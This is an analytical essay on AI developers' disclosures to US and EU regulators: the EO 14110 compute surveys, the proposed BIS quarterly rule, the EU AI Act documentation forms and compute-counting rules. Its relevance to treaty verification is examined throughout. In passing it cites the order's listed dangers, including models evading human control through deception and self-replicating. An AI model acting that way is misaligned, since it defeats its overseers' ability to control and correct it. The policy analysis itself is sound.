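# What AI developers already disclose to regulators, and what this shows about the exposure they can tolerate

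## What counts as evidence that a firm can tolerate an exposure

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and California have each required companies that build large AI models to supply or publish information about them, including the computing power used, the training data, the results of safety tests and reports of serious incidents. Some developers have also disclosed more than any law required. These disclosures also matter because governments may one day want an international agreement that limits the training of AI models, and its inspectors would need to learn some of the same facts.

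Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An agreement could forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a limit as a test case, because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the model. It argues that goodwill would not be enough, because some states may see a strategic benefit in cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state that holds back alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from everyone else's models. Both works therefore combine declarations, which are a party's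 own statements of fact, with checks by a treaty inspector from outside, who might work for a rival state.

Exposure is the chance that someone outside a firm learns a fact the firm would rather keep private. Developers have reason to worry about it because someone with enough access to confirm what a data centre's chips have been doing may also see what they produced, and could pass it to a competitor. An exposure is tolerable if, in practice, the firm discloses the fact and carries on its business rather than suing, withdrawing or refusing.

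### What developers keep to themselves

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of what AI developers guard fits that definition, though some of it fits badly:

- Model weights: whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it.
- Training code and methods: the model's architecture, the learning procedure and its settings, with which a rival could train a comparable model of its own.
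- The data mixture: which sources went into training, in what proportions and after what filtering.
- Compute totals: the training compute of a model, a clue to the developer's budget and efficiency.
- Plans: the size, timing and purpose of training runs that have not happened yet.
- Test results: what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how it failed when testers attacked it.
- Security measures: how the firm guards its weights and buildings, which is of more use to a thief than to a competitor.

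Losing weights or methods hurts a developer because a rival gains, while disclosing bad test results hurts it mostly because customers and courts find out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for reporting to governments, treats lost intellectual property, damaged reputation and legal liability as separate worries. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), a dispute over pesticide test data. The justices noted that if publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales drop, the maker has not lost a trade secret, because customers have only learned something about the product. So even if a developer fought hard against publishing a failed safety test, that would be poor evidence about trade secrets.

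### From disclosure to tolerance

The argument under examination goes like this:

1. A firm gives fact X to regulator R, under some set of protections.
2. The firm goes on training and selling models, and does not treat the disclosure as ruinous.
3. So the firm can tolerate R's knowing X.
4. A treaty inspector would be a similar recipient, under similar protection.
5. So the firm could tolerate the inspector's knowing X.

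The premise most open to dispute is that a regulator is like an inspector who may answer to a rival state. Inferring what exposure a firm can tolerate from what it does also needs some care.

A firm's conduct is better evidence of what it can tolerate than what it or its lobbyists say, mainly because a firm can easily call something a trade secret and may avoid a disclosure by doing so. An article in Lawfare recounts how companies under pressure to publish have stretched the term to cover fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the diversity of their own workforces. A firm that overstates its fears in a consultation loses nothing if it later complies without trouble. Going to court is more expensive and so more informative. One example is xAI's challenge to a California law on publishing information about training data, which Hattingh (2026) discusses in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge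 and the Future of AI Transparency*. Other examples are the suits that AI companies bring against competitors and former employees, which attorneys describe in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* as a substitute for thin legal protection elsewhere. These suits are evidence that not all talk of secrecy is posturing, because companies are spending money to keep know-how from rivals.

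In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on the same argument from conduct. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it and submit health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data and guarded them closely. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to use one firm's data, after ten years, to assess another firm's application, and to release much of the safety data to the public at any time. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property. The Court agreed that the data were property, but found no taking of anything Monsanto had submitted after the change, because the company had known the terms. The justices wrote that Monsanto's conduct showed it was "willing to bear this burden", since it had kept expanding its research and submitting data. They added in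 a footnote that a firm which valued its secrecy more than the American market could sell its pesticide abroad instead.

The footnote shows that such an inference may prove little. A firm that discloses has shown only that it expects to lose less from the exposure than from refusing. Monsanto would have lost access to the American market by refusing, so the loss it expected from the exposure could have been very large. Monsanto was also in court while it complied, so its conduct would fail the test for tolerable exposure given above, even though the justices read it as willingness.

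Compelled disclosure is therefore weaker evidence than voluntary disclosure. If a developer would face a heavy fine or lose the European market by refusing to file, its filing sets only a loose upper bound on *c*, whereas if it would lose only a little goodwill, *c* must be small. Voluntary disclosure is also imperfect evidence, because firms tend to volunteer whatever does them little harm to reveal.

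A regulator's knowing a fact often does a firm no harm unless the fact reaches a competitor, so *c* is roughly the probability of a leak times the damage it would do. Consider a hypothetical firm that would lose $10 billion from a leak. If it puts the chance of a leak from the regulator's files at 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is $10 million, and it may file readily. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is $500 million. A firm's willingness to file therefore depends on how well it expects the regulator to protect the fact, and is evidence of tolerance only for disclosure to recipients it trusts about as much. A year without apparent harm after filing is not conclusive either, since the firm may not notice that its information has been stolen.

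*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of voluntary disclosure. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may reflect a revised set of indicators and a different group of companies, but Wan and colleagues also found that some firms had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. I doubt this shows that firms cannot tolerate disclosing them, because scores varied so much among firms in the same business. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues attribute the spread to how much priority each company gives to transparency, and suggest that the big developers in the middle of the table lack a reason to do better.

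ّ

A firm may also keep quiet because its rivals do. According to Kolt and colleagues, one obstacle to voluntary reporting is that developers hesitate to accept a business risk without assurance that competitors will accept it too. A rule that binds every developer removes that obstacle, so a developer's refusal to publish a fact when its rivals do not is weak evidence that it would reject a treaty requiring all developers to declare it.

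### Seven questions to put to a disclosure

Whether a disclosure is good evidence for the argument depends on its details, and seven of them matter most.

1. Which fact does the firm disclose? Baker and colleagues judge a declaration that a firm owns a cluster of chips to be less sensitive than one about how it used them, which in their scheme would include weights and training code.
2. Who receives it? Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs to governments only, but would share safety test results with other developers and independent experts as well.
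3. How precisely? In the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the entry for the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, is a parameter count to at least two significant figures. National authorities and the firms that build on the model get a band, such as 100 to 500 billion.
4. When in the model's life? A plan is worth most to a rival before the run begins. After release, anyone can study the product.
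5. Does anyone check it? Firms may report inaccurately, by accident or on purpose. An unchecked number exposes only the number, whereas a check may expose the logs and code behind it, so a firm that tolerates declaring a fact may still balk at proving it.
6. Is it compulsory? Compulsion loosens the inference, and it can also change the facts. A duty to report test results, Kolt and colleagues warn, may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and a firm with little to report will find reporting painless.
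7. What protects the fact after filing?

A confidential filing can leave a trade secret intact. Under the law at issue in the Monsanto case, an owner loses the property right in a trade secret by revealing it to people with no duty of confidence. According to the *Transparency Chapter* of the EU code, recipients of a developer's documentation must respect its confidentiality and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under the same chapter, developers prepare the documents in advance but give the regulator its portion only on request, so filing creates no exposure if the regulator never asks.

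In the United States, the protection for what firms tell regulators depends on the statute. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, but the Supreme Court held that this penalty does not guarantee confidentiality to firms that were given no express promise of it. The Freedom of Information Act lets citizens request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) made that exemption easier to claim for information given voluntarily, which counted as confidential if the firm would not customarily publish it. Compulsory filings remained under an older test. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the Supreme Court dropped the need to show competitive harm in 2019, which has probably narrowed the difference between the two. A firm that filed voluntarily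 before that ruling may have found the exposure easy to tolerate partly because the law protected voluntary filings better than compulsory ones.

### One compute figure, disclosed in two ways

Suppose a developer used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. It could file that figure with a regulator in confidence, or publish only the order of magnitude on its website.

| | Filed in confidence | Published online |
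|---|---|---|
| Fact | Training compute | Training compute |
| Recipient | One regulator | Anyone, including rivals and foreign states |
| Precision | 2.4 × 10^25 | About 10^25 |
| Timing | After release, on request | At release |
| Check | The regulator can ask how the firm measured it | Outsiders can only estimate |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Protection | A legal duty of confidence | None |

The filed figure, given to two significant figures, is within about 2 per cent of the true value. The published figure gives only an order of magnitude, which leaves a tenfold range, say from 10^25 to 10^26. That difference is considerable for a competitor. A common rule of thumb for standard models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A competitor who had learned elsewhere that the model has 200 billion parameters could calculate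 from the filed figure that the developer trained it on about 20 trillion tokens. It could conclude only that the number was between 8 and 83 trillion from the published figure.

The figure an inspector needs depends on the agreement's training limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the published figure would be enough to show a violation. If it were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the published figure would not show whether the developer had complied, so the inspector would need the filed figure or something close to it.

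Publication is the stronger evidence about whom a firm will tell, since a firm that voluntarily publishes its rough compute total can hardly object to telling an inspector the same thing. The filing is the stronger evidence about how precise a figure the firm can tolerate disclosing, but only to an official bound by law to secrecy, and the firm had little choice about filing. A developer that did both would have shown fairly clearly that it minds outsiders knowing the exact figure but not the rough scale.

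AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, publicly disclosed its training total to three significant figures, 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, for the 2024 edition of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues note that it gave no such figure for the 2025 edition. This doesn't show whether publication had hurt the company or had just stopped seeming worthwhile, but a firm that tolerates an exposure one year may not tolerate it the next.

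## Training-run reports to the US government, 2023 to January 2025

The United States was the first of the three jurisdictions to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies with the largest models and computers. Commerce kept the answers confidential, so the public knows mainly what the department asked.

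### What section 4.2 demanded

The duties applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was trained on broad data and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards against misuse.

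A company with such a model had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from intruders;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and the safety measures that went with them.

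The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping people to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section did not require companies to run these tests, so it did not address the incentive to test less, which worries Kolt and colleagues.

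Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement covered cloud companies that rent out computers and train no large models themselves.

Section 4.2 required developers to report plans, test results and security measures, all of which they guard. A report also revealed that a model's training compute had passed a threshold, because companies had to report only models above it. Developers did not have to hand over the weights, training code or data mixture, so a company's compliance is no evidence that it could tolerate showing those to anyone.

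An executive order instructs federal agencies, and needs a statute behind it to bind private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the President secure industrial supplies for national defence. The Act also allows the President to study whether American industry can support that defence and, for such studies, to demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises. Section 4.2 of Biden's order used only the power to demand reports. The Act would have given Commerce some basis for sending inspectors, but the order did not provide for anyone to check the reports on site.

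### How the thresholds fit together

The order let Commerce define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set limits that applied until it did. A model was large enough if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological limit was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A cluster was large enough if its machines were in a single data centre, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

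No cluster reaches its theoretical maximum for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a cluster at the threshold sustains 40 per cent of its maximum, it reaches the model threshold in about a month:

- 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster at the reporting threshold would take about 39 days to complete the smallest reportable training run at 30 per cent of its peak speed, and about 23 days at 50 per cent. The order therefore covered roughly the clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip at the time, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster at the threshold would have needed about 100,000 of them.

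The cluster reports would also have let an official test the plausibility of a company's other answers. A cluster at the reporting threshold can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in six months. If its owner declared a larger run over that period, it must have used computers beyond the ones it had reported. The test can't show whether a company hid a run, because a company that declares no large run may have spent the time serving customers, training many small models, or secretly training a large one. Still, a ceiling on training compute is useful to an inspector, and calculating it requires nothing more sensitive than the cluster's computing capacity.

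### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industries, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. The bureau later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University that tracked the order's implementation, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on 26 January that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful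 systems now had to report test results and large computing clusters.

There is decent evidence that companies answered. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024), a law firm's client note from September, reported that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. A year after the order, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said companies had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. This was a press release celebrating the department's own work, but the companies could easily have contradicted a false claim.

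Commerce did not publish the answers or name the companies that gave them. At the end of May 2024, Stanford HAI noted that the department still had not said which companies had to comply. *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), a note by the law firm Mintz, pointed out that the government also had not released the text of its determination under the Defense Production Act.

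The survey apparently covered pauses, outside evaluators and benchmark scores, which is more than a list of training runs. This can be inferred from a letter that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, sent to Commerce in October 2024 about how to improve the questionnaire (SIIA, 2024). SIIA wanted less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether the right safeguards were in place. It objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. It also warned that the benchmarks the survey collected (standard tests of general ability) were imperfect and would go out of date.

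The secrecy makes the survey hard to use as evidence. Commerce's statement shows what kinds of information companies handed over, but not how detailed it was. A developer might have "notified" Commerce of its plans by giving a start date, a compute budget and a list of sites, or by saying only that it expected to train a larger model within the year.

In a September 2024 Federal Register notice, the bureau said that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded all or virtually all models then in use. Most of what companies reported about runs of that size must therefore have concerned future plans. Rivals have most to gain from knowing such plans, which makes the reports somewhat stronger evidence of what developers can tolerate. The companies that reported went on training and selling models. This supports the limited conclusion that some large developers could tolerate their own government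 knowing something of their plans in advance, when disclosure was compulsory and the government promised secrecy.

### The quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January exercise a "pilot survey". On 9 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent replacement. Under the draft, any American company or person would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Biological models would have had a separate survey.

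The proposal changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower systems, and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. Under the order, a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by dividing it between two sites. The proposal would apparently have covered the divided cluster if the connection between the sites was fast enough.

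Suppose a developer decided in March to begin a large run on 1 October. The timetable would have gone like this:

1. The developer emails a notice by 15 April, listing everything it plans until 15 October. The run is on the list.
2. The bureau replies with detailed questions, say on 1 May. The developer has 30 days to answer, so its answers arrive by 31 May.
3. If the bureau finds the answers incomplete and says so on 10 June, the developer must send a corrected version within 14 days, by 24 June.
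4. If the bureau wants something clarified, the developer has seven days, though it can ask for more time.

Officials would have had a fairly full account of the run by early July, about three months before it began. The developer would have listed the run again in its July and October notices. Once it had nothing to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to officials.

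The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2, but the draft allowed the bureau to add others, including any about the safety and reliability of models or risks to national security. A developer deciding whether it could accept the rule would therefore have had to consider questions not yet written.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's advisory, warned that companies that failed to notify could be ordered to produce the information, criminally prosecuted, or both. Companies also had a mild incentive to report, because the bureau wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of certain models, and Wilson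 Sonsini told clients that public funding might follow.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have covered all the answers. It forbids the government to publish or disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This protection is close to the express promise of confidentiality that mattered in the Monsanto case, although the President alone can lift it.

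### What the industry objected to

Three trade associations submitted comments on 11 October 2024, the last day of the comment period: SIIA; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American business in general; and CCIA, which represents computer and internet companies (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024). They made similar requests.

| | CCIA | SIIA | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
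|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Report once or twice a year; 60 days to answer follow-up questions | Report once or twice a year | Report once a year |
| Burden | Estimate of hours far too low | Reports take considerably longer than estimated | Estimate too low, judging by a survey of members |
| Storage | Published security protocols; something safer than email; explicit exemption from Freedom of Information requests | Isolated storage with strict access controls; no email; clarity about Freedom of Information requests | Confidential, secure and exempt from Freedom of Information requests |
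| Content | Essential data only; clearer limits on what counts as training; consultation on the questions | Only data critical to national security; room for explanation; revised questions | Clearer instructions on what to report |

None of the three asked Commerce to drop training plans, ownership of weights, red-team results or cluster locations from the reports. This was an obvious opportunity to object if the industry found it intolerable to tell the government these things.

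There are two reasons not to read too much into the associations' silence. First, the bureau had invited comments on the schedule, storage and thresholds, and had pointed out that the order itself dictated much of the content, so an association that objected to the content would have been asking officials to disobey the President. Second, the associations' letters are only indirect evidence of what developers thought. Associations write for hundreds of members, at most a handful of which would have had to report, and a developer with a particular fear might not have wanted to raise it in a public letter.

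The complaint about burden is the least convincing. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours comes to 333 hours each per year, or about 83 per quarterly report. The Chamber mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that the bureau expected of a respondent, but with only five respondents the same total would come to 1,000 hours each. Its better point was that the reports would require work from the people who run the computers, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. The true figure may well have been several times the estimate. Even at ten times 333 hours, the work would have occupied about two full-time employees at a company able to buy tens of thousands of chips. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, described the costs as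 minimal compared with those of developing large models.

The frequency of reports affects how much the government learns in advance. With quarterly notices, any run that a developer had planned for at least three months would have appeared in a notice before it started. Under the Chamber's annual schedule, a notice sent in January would have covered plans until July. A run that began in September and lasted 29 days would have ended more than three months before the next notice. A six-monthly schedule would have missed less, but none of the associations suggested that reports look further ahead to make up for being less frequent. Leading labs have since begun releasing models more often. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading lab's major releases was about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days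 in 2026. At the later pace, a lab would release about seven models between annual reports.

The associations had good reason to worry about storage. The draft asked companies to announce their plans by ordinary email. SIIA objected that sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox, and mentioned recent breaches of information held by the government. Groups that supported the reporting rule were also concerned about security. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called the proposal valuable in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), but asked for end-to-end encryption, strict access controls, and guidelines on whom the bureau could share the reports with. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Since supporters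 of the rule also asked for better security, the associations' request was probably not a pretext for avoiding the reports. The associations were trying to make a leak less likely, and did not say that the damage from one would be too great to risk at all.

The comments about content concerned misunderstanding more than secrecy. CCIA wanted a list of activities that did not count as training, because the draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. SIIA asked for open-ended questions so that a company could explain, for example, that it had put some safeguards in the finished application rather than in the model itself. A company's worry about how an official will read its answer is a worry about its reputation or future regulation, and better questions can ease it.

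SIIA and CCIA also wanted the bureau to adopt a common method for counting training compute. According to SIIA, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had agreed on proposed principles for this after the January survey. This suggests that the industry could tolerate disclosing its compute totals, since it would otherwise have had little reason to help standardise them. But the associations may simply have wanted companies near the threshold to be able to tell whether a run exceeded it.

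Among the other commenters, Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds in principle. METR wanted more detail about tests. It asked the bureau to restore the executive order's list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which the draft's binding text had left out. It also suggested that Commerce collect scores on named benchmarks and a checklist of each company's security measures. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, asked for a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. Either would have let the government check companies' statements against another source. The trade associations' letters therefore show how companies reacted to self-reporting, but give little evidence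 of how they would have reacted to verification.

### Whether the law allowed it

Companies also had allies who thought the reporting requirement was unlawful. Stanford HAI's tracker mentions pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. In January 2025, *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, set out the legal argument against the requirement.

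Mehra accepts that the Defense Production Act's wording on the President's power to demand information is broad, but argues that the President may use that power only to carry out the Act, which is meant to ensure that critical goods are available for national defence. Earlier presidents used the Act to prioritise defence contracts during the Korean War, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI models were not in short supply, and Mehra thinks the government wanted the reports mainly to prepare for future regulation. A court might therefore apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive a power of great economic or political significance.

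Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. Mehra quotes lines about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content as the aims of the reporting duties, but these lines come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 itself concerns national defence and critical infrastructure. In its notice, the bureau also relied on the clause that allows studies of the industrial base, and gave examples of manufacturers using AI in military vehicles, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Mehra quotes that clause but does little to explain why a survey of AI developers falls outside it. The historical objection is stronger, because Mehra surveys earlier uses and finds nothing much like a standing duty to report on a new technology.

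Mehra believes that the President could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order responded to specific foreign threats. This argument is about who may compel reports and for what purpose, and doesn't depend on whether a developer could tolerate the disclosure.

The legal doubt makes the companies' answers to the survey slightly more informative, because a developer that regarded the questions as ruinous had a respectable case to take to court. Mehra was predicting how judges might respond to a challenge, which suggests that none had yet ruled on one. However, a developer would have looked bad suing the government to avoid describing its safety tests, so it might have tolerated a good deal of exposure before doing so.

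### Revocation, and the answers left behind

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, confirmed the repeal. Trump had promised it before he took office, and the revoking order also covered many of his predecessor's policies outside AI. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that developers had found the reports intolerable, though some in the industry were no doubt glad that the reports ended.

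Commerce had not finalised the quarterly rule by then, and the revocation removed the instruction the rule was based on. The department appears never to have issued a final version, though it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the draft. The United States therefore never tested the arrangement that most resembles a treaty declaration, in which developers would have described their plans every three months to officials who could keep asking questions. Companies had answered a pilot survey, but a single round of answers is easier to tolerate than a permanent duty. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the revoked order. The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which made its review of new models voluntary.

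It is also unclear whether Commerce kept the survey answers, shared them with other agencies or deleted them. The revocation did not make them public, because section 705(d) protects them and a President cannot repeal a statute by revoking an executive order. But section 705(d) also lets the President release the information after finding that secrecy is contrary to the national defence, and Trump gained that power when he took office. A developer that answered in early 2024 therefore had to trust both the Biden administration and whoever won the election that November not to release its answers.

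## Training compute and technical documents under the EU AI Act, from August 2025

The EU AI Act's reporting duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a little over six months after Trump revoked the American ones. The Act applies directly in every member state and covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products.

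A developer's duties under the Act depend mainly on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Developers of such models have stricter duties.

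### Who must document what

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties involve facts that developers prefer to keep private.

Annex XI lists what the regulators' documentation must contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, an online copy, the list includes:

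- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- how the developer trained it, with the key design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the data came from, how much there was and how the developer filtered it;
- the computing power, time and energy that training took.

Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results, their red-team testing measures, and a description of how the system's software components fit together.

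Companies that build on the model get less information than regulators do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type, provenance and curation of the data. It leaves out compute, training time, energy and the size of the dataset. A developer has the most to lose from these disclosures, because a customer may also be a competitor or become one.

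Article 53 also gives developers some grounds for withholding information from customers to protect trade secrets, but its duty to document the model for regulators has no such qualification. Instead, regulators must keep what they receive confidential. On paper, then, a developer can't refuse to give the AI Office information covered by Annex XI just because it is a trade secret.

Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The regulator can learn an exempt model's size and structure from the published weights, but not what data or how much compute went into it.

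### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes give little detail about how exact the answers must be. The Model Documentation Form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) supplies that detail and combines both annexes in one document. A developer that follows the code commits to having at least the information in the form ready when its model goes on the market, though it may use a different layout. Other developers must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

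These are the fields that come closest to what developers guard:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Design of the model | General description with reasons, about 100 words | Same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
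| Training process | About 400 words, and 200 more on the reasons for key choices | Same | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Tick boxes | Same | Same |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing of data | About 300 words | Same | Same |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
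| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four bands | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| When the developer sends it | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Without waiting for a request |

The word counts are only recommendations, but they show how much detail the drafters expected. The form's example of an architecture is "a transformer architecture", which describes nearly every large language model. Its example for the training process lists the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of passes over the data, and a second stage of training on human preferences. A competent rival would learn little from this. The settings, code and techniques that make one company's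 training run better than another's would not fit into 400 words, and the form does not require them.

The form also requires little detail about data. A developer ticks boxes for web crawling, user data, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, synthetic data and other sources. It then describes its methods and the general character of the data, such as the languages and subject areas. The form has no field for the share of training data that came from each source, although these proportions are a large part of what makes a data mixture valuable.

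The parameter bands protect the largest models most. The top band is "more than 1 trillion", so a customer would see the same entry for a model with two trillion parameters as for one with ten trillion. Annex XII requires developers to give customers "the number of parameters", and a band meets that requirement only on a loose reading. The drafters may have relied on the trade-secret qualification in Article 53.

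*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the general principle that sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The form applies this principle to numbers as well as to subjects. The AI Office, a single body, gets exact figures, while authorities across 27 countries get rounded ones.

This makes the form a useful model for an inspection agreement, but it also makes compliance weaker evidence of what developers can tolerate. If every developer completed and submitted the whole form, that would show they could tolerate a regulator knowing their total compute, dataset size and parameter count. As with the American reports, it would be no evidence that they could tolerate a regulator seeing their weights, code or data mixture.

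### How the EU counts training compute

The European Commission's guidelines tell developers that, when calculating training compute, they should generally include all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of existing models, it also has to count the compute used to train them.

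Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-team tests, which measure the model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that taught the staff something but contributed nothing else to the model;
- the training of a "parent" model, in cases where the developer used a parent's outputs to teach a smaller model (a technique called distillation);
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
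- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access.

The total therefore measures the compute that went into one product. An inspector enforcing a limit on training runs would need to know about all the computing a developer's chips had done. If a developer trained a parent model above the limit, kept it in-house, and distilled it into a small model for sale, the small model's compute figure could be accurate under the EU method and still leave out the parent's training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the developer might not have to report the parent.

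The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that speed it achieves on average. The architecture-based method starts from the model, and multiplies the number of passes the model makes through its data by the number of operations in each pass. For many large language models this reduces to the rule of thumb mentioned earlier,

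C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

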